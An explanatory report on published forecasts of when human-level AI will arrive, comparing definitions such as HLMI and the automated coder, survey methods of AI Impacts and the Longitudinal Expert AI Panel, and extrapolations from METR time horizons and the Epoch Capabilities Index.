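# Forecasts of human-level AI and the policies proposed to governments in response

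## What is being predicted, and the terms used

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Researchers, professional forecasters and AI companies publish estimates of when it will arrive. Many of them urge governments to act on those estimates, for instance by testing advanced models for security risks, restricting exports of computer chips or slowing development down.

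Forecasts of human-level AI published in 2026 give dates from 2027 to about 2050. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who work with a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, wrote in November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace the human researchers at an AI company would probably arrive during 2027. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of AI experts and skilled forecasters who are surveyed regularly, gave later dates. Its median expert gave 2050 for AGI and its median superforecaster 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Most superforecasters earned the label by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a US government forecasting tournament (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Their record is mostly on geopolitical questions.

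Some of this gap is disagreement about how fast AI will improve. Some of it may be timing, since the panel answered in April and May and the November forecast could draw on another half a year of evidence. The two groups were also predicting different things. The November forecast was about AI that can replace AI researchers, while the panel's also covered other workers, such as accountants. An AI that can replace AI researchers might not be able to replace accountants.

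### Basic vocabulary and the state of AI in December 2026

Developers train an AI model by running a program that adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, until the model's output matches examples or scores well on practice tasks. Compute is the amount of calculation this takes. Running the finished model, called inference, also takes compute for every answer. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. An AI agent is a model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a programmer's command line, that works through a job in many steps without a person directing each one.

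In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) names four drivers of progress: pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text; reinforcement learning, in which it practises on scored tasks; extra compute while the model answers; and better software for turning models into agents. He argued in March 2025 that all four would keep working through 2028, and so far they have.

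The best models of December 2026 can work alone for long stretches, often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. A common measure of the programming work is the time horizon, introduced by the testing organisation METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the leading model at about five hours in January and its successor at about twelve by early March, both at 50% success. A higher success rate gives a shorter horizon, so these figures are not directly comparable with the three hours and six minutes at 80% success that METR reported in May for a newer model, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. The estimates are also becoming less precise,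 because METR has few tasks long enough to be difficult for the best models. The 95% confidence interval around the twelve-hour figure ran from 5.3 hours to 66.

AI now also speeds up AI development. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated this autumn that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

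### Seven thresholds

Forecasters have attached dates to at least seven different thresholds. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence" and "full automation of labour". Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, described "powerful AI" in advice to the White House. The automated coder, the superhuman AI researcher and top-expert-dominating AI come from the AI Futures Project. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives tests for these three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives the simpler wording for the automated coder that appears below.

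| Term | What AI must be able to do | Limit on cost or compute |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Every task, unaided, better than human workers | Cheaper than the workers |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation, unaided, better than human workers | Cheaper than the workers |
| AGI, on the expert panel's definition | Outperform a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it; the system must be commercially available | At most five times the cost of the human labour |
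| Powerful AI | Match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines; use every interface open to a person at a computer; work alone for hours, days or weeks; control laboratory and factory equipment through digital connections | None stated |
| Automated coder (AC) | Enough coding that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding | 5% of the company's compute |
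| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Enough research that a company would sooner rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI | 1% of the company's compute for research decisions, 5% for coding |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks; in practice, fully automate 95% of US remote jobs after three months' preparation with a large technology company's resources | Any tenth of those jobs at one time, on half of US AI compute |

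A company has an automated coder if it would rather have AI and no programmers than programmers and no AI. Its programmers may still be useful, so it can reach this milestone without anyone losing a job. The superhuman AI researcher is defined by the same kind of choice, but the AI is compared with much stronger humans. It must also have what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, which is skill at setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.

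Cost limits and the scope of the work can decide whether a system meets a definition. A system that did every desk job superbly at three times a worker's pay would meet the panel's definition but not HLMI's, because it would cost more than the workers. Even at half the pay, it would not meet HLMI's if no machine could wire a house, because "every task" includes physical ones. The panel also counts only systems that a customer can buy, whereas an automated coder or superhuman researcher could exist inside one company for some time before outsiders knew of it.

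Anthropic's description is the hardest to check. The fullest attempt to pin it down is Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which draws on an earlier essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The essay sets a higher bar than the submission: millions of copies of the system, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. From this Redwood Research derives three tests. Powerful AI should be able to automate, fully or nearly so,

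- AI research and development,
- the remote part of scientific research at any given company or laboratory, in most fields,
- the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

Redwood interprets the prediction as having failed if AI obviously cannot do any of these by the start of July 2027. That seems a fair reading, though it is not Anthropic's own.

The wording of a question alone may shift a forecast by decades. The 2023 survey's combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116, even though the two events seem nearly the same, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The difference between those dates is about three times the whole spread between 2027 and 2050. Grace and colleagues do not know why it is so large. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption,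 and only the labour question had respondents consider particular jobs first, such as surgeon and truck driver. Respondents may also have pictured machines taking over every job, although the instructions for both questions were to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

### One system against the seven thresholds

An AI system might prove famous theorems but still need a person to step in every few days when running an office's mail, accounts and calendar.

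It plainly falls short of HLMI, which covers every task, and of full automation of labour, because managing an office is an occupation. (The survey's respondents were not consistent about what "every task" involves. They put solving a long-standing problem in mathematics 27 years away, in 2050, which is three years later than machines able to do everything.)

Whether the system meets the panel's definition of AGI is harder to judge. It must beat strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, including office management, but only on 90% of the tasks in each. It could still qualify if a person steps in for one task in twenty. But if it loses track of any work lasting more than a few days, it fails in office management and probably in many other occupations as well. TED-AI exempts whole jobs rather than tasks, and office management could in principle be among the 5% of remote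 jobs it exempts. But a weakness at long, untidy work is unlikely to affect only one occupation.

Anthropic's description of powerful AI requires ability in most disciplines, and a system that proves theorems covers only one. The description also requires independent work over days or weeks "much like a highly capable employee would", and someone could argue that spending a week on a proof meets this requirement. Redwood's test about white-collar jobs would rule the system out.

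The definitions of the remaining two terms, the automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher, do not include office work or proving theorems. The system might meet both thresholds or neither, depending on how well it writes code and chooses experiments. An AI company could have replaced its entire research staff with AI and still need people for other jobs, such as reception.

So the 2027 forecast for a superhuman AI researcher does not directly contradict the panel's forecast of 2050, but the two groups still disagree. TED-AI requires at least as much skill as the panel's AGI, and Lifland and colleagues give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the panel's median expert gives AGI only a 25% chance by 2039. The earlier forecast depends on automated researchers quickly improving AI at everything else. The AI Futures Project calls its own conversion from research ability to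 general ability "very rough", and this step probably deserves the most scrutiny.

### How to read a forecast

A careful forecast gives the probability that the event will have happened by each date. It is usually drawn as a curve that starts near zero and rises over time. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how analysts build such curves from surveys. They fit a curve to the few points each respondent gives, then combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement. The median is the year in which the curve crosses 50%, and the quartiles are the years in which it crosses 25% and 75%.

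For the panel's experts, those three years are 2039, 2050 and 2065. Quoting only 2050 leaves out the one-in-four chance they give to AGI by 2039.

Most of these curves are lopsided, because an event can come only a little sooner than expected but a great deal later. Eli Lifland's December 2025 forecast for the automated coder had its 10% point in mid-2027, its median in mid-2032 and its 90% point in 2085. In a curve like this, the most likely year falls before the median. This difference led to a well-known misunderstanding of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). *AI 2027* described a detailed scenario in which AI surpasses people in 2027, and many readers took that year as the date the authors expected. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

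Forecasts made in words are less precise than numerical ones. Anthropic told the White House that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Read literally, this gives an earliest date but no probability. Redwood Research found that some of the company's other statements seem to imply a better-than-even chance and others one in four, and it assumed about 50% for the sake of argument.

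Many forecasts also hold only under a condition. The panel's dates assume that, before 2100, a majority of panellists will agree that AGI exists, and the median expert gives that an 80% probability. A rough calculation shows how much this matters:

- chance of AGI by 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%
- chance of AGI by 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.50 ÷ 0.80), which happens in the late 2050s if the conditional probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. This date is approximate because the calculation multiplies medians that may come from different people. Strictly speaking, the panellists were also predicting when they would agree that AGI had arrived, so an expert who expects AGI in 2040 and then five years of argument about whether it counts should answer 2045.

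The AI Futures Project's November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had acknowledged that they had not been clear about this, and that some of them had been assuming no slowdown while their published notes implied the opposite. Their forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Anyone who thinks governments or companies may slow development would therefore expect later dates. If a government did slow it and no superhuman researcher appeared in 2027, the forecast would not have been wrong, because its assumption would not have held.

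## Surveys of researchers and forecasters

For about ten years, surveys of AI experts have mostly put human-level AI around the middle of this century. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported median estimates of a 50% chance by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel still gave 2050 in spring 2026, although AI had improved greatly in between.

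A survey's forecast date for human-level AI partly reflects what experts think. It also depends on how the organisers chose the experts, worded the question and combined the answers, and those choices can move the date by decades.

### From answers to a date

The longest-running survey series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. The 2023 round is a good example because anyone can download the answers and rerun the analysis.

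The organisers took names from the author lists of six leading AI conferences and journals. They wrote to everyone whose contact details they could find, about 20,000 people, and 2,778 answered, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and many respondents received $50.

Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions, so 1,714 people gave forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, and 774 for full automation of labour, which covers every occupation. Grace and colleagues asked each question in two ways. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the probability by three given dates, such as 10, 20 and 40 years ahead.

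Either way, the organisers have three points per person and need a whole curve. They used gamma distributions, a standard family of curves with two adjustable numbers that together set how soon and how steeply the curve rises. Such a curve can match two of a person's points exactly, but usually not all three. Adamczewski shows one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years but whose fitted curve reached 99.98% by then. But the combined result barely changed when Adamczewski switched to curves that pass through every point.

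How the curves are combined matters more. For each year, Grace and colleagues averaged the probabilities from everyone's curves, and the published date is the year in which that average reaches 50%. Suppose three people put the chance of some milestone by 2045 at 2%, 10% and 90%. The median is 10%, but the average is 34% because of the one high answer.

The average also changes little when a low estimate becomes much lower. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the average is 5.5%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the average only falls to 5.05%. This is a flaw only if people who write 0.1% mean something different from 1%.

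Averaging the years instead of the probabilities does not work, because a few people gave extremely large numbers. The mean answer for the number of years until a 50% chance of full automation of labour was about 784,000, and the median was 70.

### Results from 2016 to 2024

| Round | Researchers who answered | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of full automation of labour by |
|---|---|---|---|
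| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | More than 60 years after HLMI |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys. The organisers also expanded the pool of respondents from two publication venues to six, but Grace and colleagues saw no notable effect on people's opinions.

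For the 32 particular tasks that appeared in both rounds, such as folding laundry, the 50% date moved earlier by an average of only one year, and for 11 of them it moved later. Most of these tasks were forecast to be less than ten years away, so their dates had less room to move. Even so, the thirteen-year shift for "every task" is strangely large by comparison. It suggests that answers about "every task" reflect a general sense of how AI is going more than an estimate of the work that remains.

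AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the survey's fourth round, which ran in December 2024. AI Impacts summed up the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The results came out 21 months later, in September 2026, and by then at least one answer was out of date. Todd points out that the median estimate for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one that same month.

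### Asking for years or for probabilities

Researchers who named a number of years expected HLMI much sooner than those who named a probability. The 50% point was 2040 (17 years from 2023) for those given probabilities, who named years, and 2057 (34 years) for those given dates, who named probabilities. The published figure of 2047 gives the two groups equal weight. Since the organisers assigned people to the two groups at random, the difference must come from the form of the question.

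The same thing happened in 2016 and 2022, and nobody knows which form is more accurate. Someone who wanted to report an early or late date could pick the half of the sample that gave it and still correctly quote a large survey of AI researchers.

Changes between survey rounds are easier to trust than the forecast dates, because AI Impacts has kept the wording of its questions almost identical. In 2022 the combined forecast was 37 years until human-level AI. In 2023 even the slower half of the sample gave a shorter forecast than that, so researchers had come to expect human-level AI sooner.

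### Why "all tasks" comes 69 years before "all occupations"

The gap between 2047 and 2116 is already there in the raw answers, before anyone fits a curve. These are the median answers that Adamczewski tabulates:

| | HLMI (every task) | Full automation of labour (every occupation) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
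| Chance at the longest date offered | 50% within 40 years | 10% within 50 years |

Grace and colleagues also suggest that respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupation" but not "task". Before answering about all occupations, respondents had to name one that they thought would be among the last to be automated. The most common choices were computer and mathematical jobs, ahead of science, healthcare and management, which means many of these researchers had just been thinking about why work like their own would be hard to automate.

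The answers about a single job count against the idea that the later date comes from the last job, the one hardest to automate. According to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the median respondent gave AI a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job within ten years and a 10% chance within twenty. For every task, the median answers were 10% and 30%. These answers are inconsistent, because a machine that does every task better than people can also do everything an AI researcher does, so the chance for that job should be at least as high.

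Respondents therefore become more pessimistic as soon as they consider a single occupation. The assumption about science probably can't explain this either. To lower 30% to 10%, respondents would have to expect a major disruption to science in about two cases out of three, and expect it to stop AI from reaching the milestone every time. The explanation probably has to do with how people think about jobs. Perhaps people who picture a particular job notice difficulties that they overlook when they read "every task", in which case the later dates are the more careful ones. Or they may find it hard to imagine a familiar job without a person in it. The survey can't distinguish between these two explanations.

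Adamczewski treats the two questions as one, pooling the answers and taking medians instead of averages. This gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He also found that the 2047 figure had received far more attention than the 2116 figure, although Grace and colleagues gave them equal prominence.

Pooling makes sense if both questions describe the same event in different words, but less sense if half the respondents were thinking about robots and the other half were not. Adamczewski has moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement and very low confidence that using medians is. The 2073 estimate therefore shows that a reasonable analysis of the same answers can give a date 26 years later than 2047, but it isn't really a correction.

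He also recommends showing how much the experts disagree. The middle half of them put the chance of automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. For full automation of labour by 2080 or 2100, answers cluster near zero and near certainty, so an average of 50% would match almost no one's answer. He would prefer that the survey's users quote two points, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, rather than a single year.

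### Who answers

About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took the survey. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which a rate of around 10% was typical for invitation lists of this size. The response rate matters less than whether the people who answered differ from those who didn't.

Most of the criticism concerns the survey's questions on human extinction and the possibility that people worried about AI were more willing to take part. AI Impacts has good answers to the second criticism. Of those who started the survey, 95% finished it. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe as everyone else, 5%.

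None of this reveals much about the forecast dates, for which the most relevant evidence is geographical. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, but were only 84% as likely as the average invitee to respond. A representative sample would therefore probably have given a slightly earlier date.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes a possible bias in the other direction, which is that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field. If people go into AI research partly because they expect it to succeed, even a full response would not remove this bias. Researchers also specialize in building AI, which is a different skill from predicting its progress. Someone can publish good papers on one kind of algorithm without having thought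 hard about the pace of the whole field.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The panel differs from the AI Impacts survey in its membership and frequency. The Forecasting Research Institute has sent questions to the same group roughly every month since the summer of 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a report on the panel's second round, lists 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The same questions were also answered by 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Fewer than a quarter of the experts were computer scientists, which weakens the panel on technical questions but probably helps on questions about jobs and the economy.

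The institute surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can track changes in their views. In the first wave, it asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade", electricity is at level 8, and agriculture is at level 9. Level 10 is for events as momentous as the rise of humans. The institute repeated the question in Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times.

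Their expectations rose slightly, from an average of 7.86 to 8.06 among the experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among the superforecasters. About three-quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level. In Wave 8 as a whole, the experts gave AI a 70% chance of reaching at least level 8 by 2040, including an 11% chance of reaching level 10.

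Wave 8 also produced the AGI dates given earlier. The experts and the superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that AGI comes before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

These dates are hard to reconcile with the AI Impacts survey. That survey asked about HLMI, which is a harder threshold because it includes physical work and has a stricter cost limit. The panel also answered more than two years later, after a great deal of progress. For both reasons, its experts should have given a date earlier than 2047, but they gave a later one. The mix of people surveyed or the wording of the questions may explain this. The discrepancy suggests that a difference of a few years between two surveys means very little.

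The institute's summary post also describes AGI in two ways. The main text uses the definition given earlier, which compares AI with 90th-percentile professionals. A footnote describes a system that outperforms the best humans at the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This is a higher standard of performance, but the system doesn't have to meet it in every occupation, and there is no limit on cost. The dates most likely refer to the definition in the main text, because the post presents it as part of the question.

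### What the panel's 2050 means

The institute's heading for this result gives 2050 as the median forecast but omits the condition that AGI arrives before 2100. Factoring in the 80% chance of that moves the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving to the late 2050s, as in the earlier calculation, and lowers the chance of AGI by 2065 from 75% to 60%.

That calculation multiplies the medians of two separate questions, and an invented panel of three shows how far off the result could be:

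| Panellist | Chance of AGI before 2100 | If so, chance by 2050 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| C | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 16% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the median panellist's overall chance is 16%.

The error disappears if the panellists rank in the same order on both questions, with those surest that AGI will come also expecting it soonest, because the same person then gives the median answer to both. The real panel probably comes close to this, since most reasons for thinking AGI will come at all are also reasons for thinking it will come sooner. The institute could check for the error by multiplying each person's answers together before taking the median.

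Another objection is that the panellists were predicting their own panel's answers. It first arose over a question in which the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. Bouchard (2025) pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that the institute had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

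Those are different claims. Suppose every expert is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". The average answer is 23%, yet every expert expects a large majority to choose something else. Now suppose every expert thinks there is a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose "rapid". The average is again 23%, but now it can be read as a probability. The published figure alone isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

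The institute accepted the point and changed the wording in its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. It now describes the result as the share of panellists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario.

Bouchard also complained that even the "slow" scenario was very advanced, with household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. This objection seems less serious, because anyone who expected less progress could still choose "slow" as the nearest match, though the answers would not show how many people did.

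The AGI question avoids the first mistake because the panellists gave a probability for a definite event, that more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Nobody is likely to test an AI system against leading professionals in every desk job, so a vote at least gives the forecast a way to come true or false. But the panel could agree years late, or be swept along by excitement and agree too early. Its members will also change over the decades, and the people voting in 2050 may use a different standard from those who made the forecast.

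The experts also disagree widely. In 2025 the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put it at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. With opinions that far apart, the median depends heavily on who is on the panel.

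### Metaculus and other groups of forecasters

Metaculus is a website that combines volunteers' predictions, and its forecasts have done well on near-term political and economic events. Its AGI question has drawn nearly 2,000 responses. In February 2026 the average forecast was a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, 80,000 Hours reports. In 2020 the median forecast put AGI 50 years away. Over the year to February 2026, however, the 25% and 50% dates each moved two years later.

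The Metaculus definition has four parts, one of which requires general robotic ability. 80,000 Hours thinks this part makes the definition too strict, because an AI that could do every desk job would not qualify if it handled a robot arm poorly. It also thinks the definition is too lenient, because a system could qualify without being able to work independently for long stretches or come up with new scientific ideas, and so could still be unable to do most remote jobs.

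Two other groups have used the same definition, which makes the effect of who is answering easier to see. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. A year later Samotsvety, a team of very successful forecasters who follow AI closely, gave about 28% by 2030. ChatGPT was released between the two forecasts and must explain some of the difference. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the superforecasters on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel still gave a median of 2047 in 2026, even though their definition does not include robotics.

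People who volunteer for AI forecasting generally give early dates. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a survey, open to anyone, in which the median date for AI better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030. People who think AGI is a century away have less reason to take part in such a survey.

These volunteers may also know more. Their combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmark scores, whereas the institute itself said in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that the panel's median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress on a test of difficult programming problems. This is a reason to take the early dates more seriously than the number of respondents who gave them would justify, but a limited one, because a person can predict next year's benchmark scores correctly without knowing how much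 of an accountant's job those benchmarks leave out.

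## Extrapolating from benchmark results

Another way to forecast AI is to measure what it can do now, work out how fast that has been improving and assume the improvement will continue. This needs a measure that can keep rising for years, and most benchmarks can't. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test. Those scores can hardly rise further, however much AI improves. METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index have no fixed maximum, so most extrapolations use one or the other.

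### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four file names. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another. An eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster.

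METR first timed skilled professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, on the tasks. It defined each task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow person. METR then ran each AI model about eight times on every task, with the same instructions, and scored each attempt as a pass or a fail.

The next step was to fit a logistic curve for each model, relating its success rate to the logarithm of task length:

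chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, and h and β are the two numbers that make the curve fit the model's results best. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

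For 80% success, the bracket equals 1/4, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and a smaller fraction if β is lower. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1.

Success falls this gradually because tasks of the same length vary in how hard they are for AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time and had mixed results on the rest. It reaches 80% only at shorter lengths, where few tasks are too hard for it.

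Many jobs need a success rate above 80%. With β at 1, a model with a 50% horizon of twelve hours would have a 99% horizon of only seven minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a person, not how long the model works. A model with a twelve-hour horizon usually finishes a twelve-hour task several times faster than a person would. A thousand one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time.

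### The trend so far

These are METR's estimates for some of the leading models:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

Kwa and colleagues calculated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizon had doubled at almost the same rate.

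Progress has since sped up. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. After METR revised its estimates in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put the current pace at about tenfold a year (a doubling every 3.6 months), compared with threefold before 2024.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newest results, published on 20 November, from a round of tests that included much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report that draws on The Information, the horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months, and recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That figure presumably refers to a 50% success rate,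 as METR's headline numbers usually do.

### A worked example: eight-hour tasks

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when an AI would reach 80% success on software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The median expert answered 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037.

The trend gives a much earlier date. The April preview of Anthropic's Mythos had an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

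- growth needed: 8 ÷ 3.1 = 2.58 times
- doublings needed: log₂ 2.58 = 1.37
- at four months per doubling: 5.5 months, so autumn 2026
- at seven months per doubling: 9.6 months, so early 2027

For 2030 to be right, each doubling would have to take about three years. The experts had little time to consider the Mythos result, which METR published only three days before the survey closed. But even from the previous record of 1.5 hours, the same calculation gives a date in 2027.

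The experts' forecasts are also hard to reconcile with each other. Their median for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling about every seven months. For the figure to be eight hours in 2030, progress would have to slow to a doubling about every three years as soon as 2026 ended. Some panellists may have had a reason to expect that, but it seems more likely that people follow the trend when asked about this year and rely on a general impression when asked about a distant milestone.

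AI has probably reached an 80% time horizon of eight hours, or come close. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is 40 hours, the usual gap between 50% and 80% horizons gives an 80% horizon of 7 to 10 hours. Todd was a little more cautious in October, when he thought his forecast of six hours by the end of the year was on track. The highest figure, 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September, comes from converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons. Naam (2026) quotes it in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* in order to criticize it.

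### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation, builds its index with item-response theory, a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different exams. The method takes models' scores on many benchmarks and estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, choosing the values that best fit all the scores together. A model that gets 60% on a hard benchmark therefore ranks above one that gets 60% on an easy benchmark, even if the two models have no benchmark in common. When the best models all score close to 100% on an old benchmark, their scores on harder ones can still distinguish them.

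Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 at its release, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). By 11 November, Epoch AI's newsletter listed GPT-6 Astra at 169 and the new Claude Fable 5.2 at a record 174. A week later, GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2. At 14 points a year, a five-point lead is about four months of progress. But GPT-6 Astra's score had changed by three points since its release, so small differences between models mean little.

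A model's abilities can also be more uneven than a single number shows. In Lee's separate scores, GPT-6 Astra got 170 for mathematics, then a record, but 164 for software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

The index covers more kinds of work than METR's tasks do, but a score of 174 has no everyday meaning, unlike "eight hours of a programmer's work". *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes this as a drawback of combining so many benchmarks. Nobody knows which score would correspond to AGI, so a forecaster has to convert the index into something else first. It is also hard to tell whether a rise from 160 to 170 is as large an improvement as one from 130 to 140, so it is risky to read much into the exact shape of the curve.

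### Few long tasks

METR already had too few long tasks in 2025. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models that year had horizons of between one and four hours, a range with only 14 tasks. In January 2026, METR enlarged the collection to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the new collection "now nearly saturated". Only five of its tasks took 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

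With so little data, small modelling choices can change the estimate substantially. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) recalculated the twelve-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 in several ways. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut it to about seven hours. Counting every task under 15 minutes as passed lowered it to nine hours, even though that would have been a better performance. This happens because occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length.

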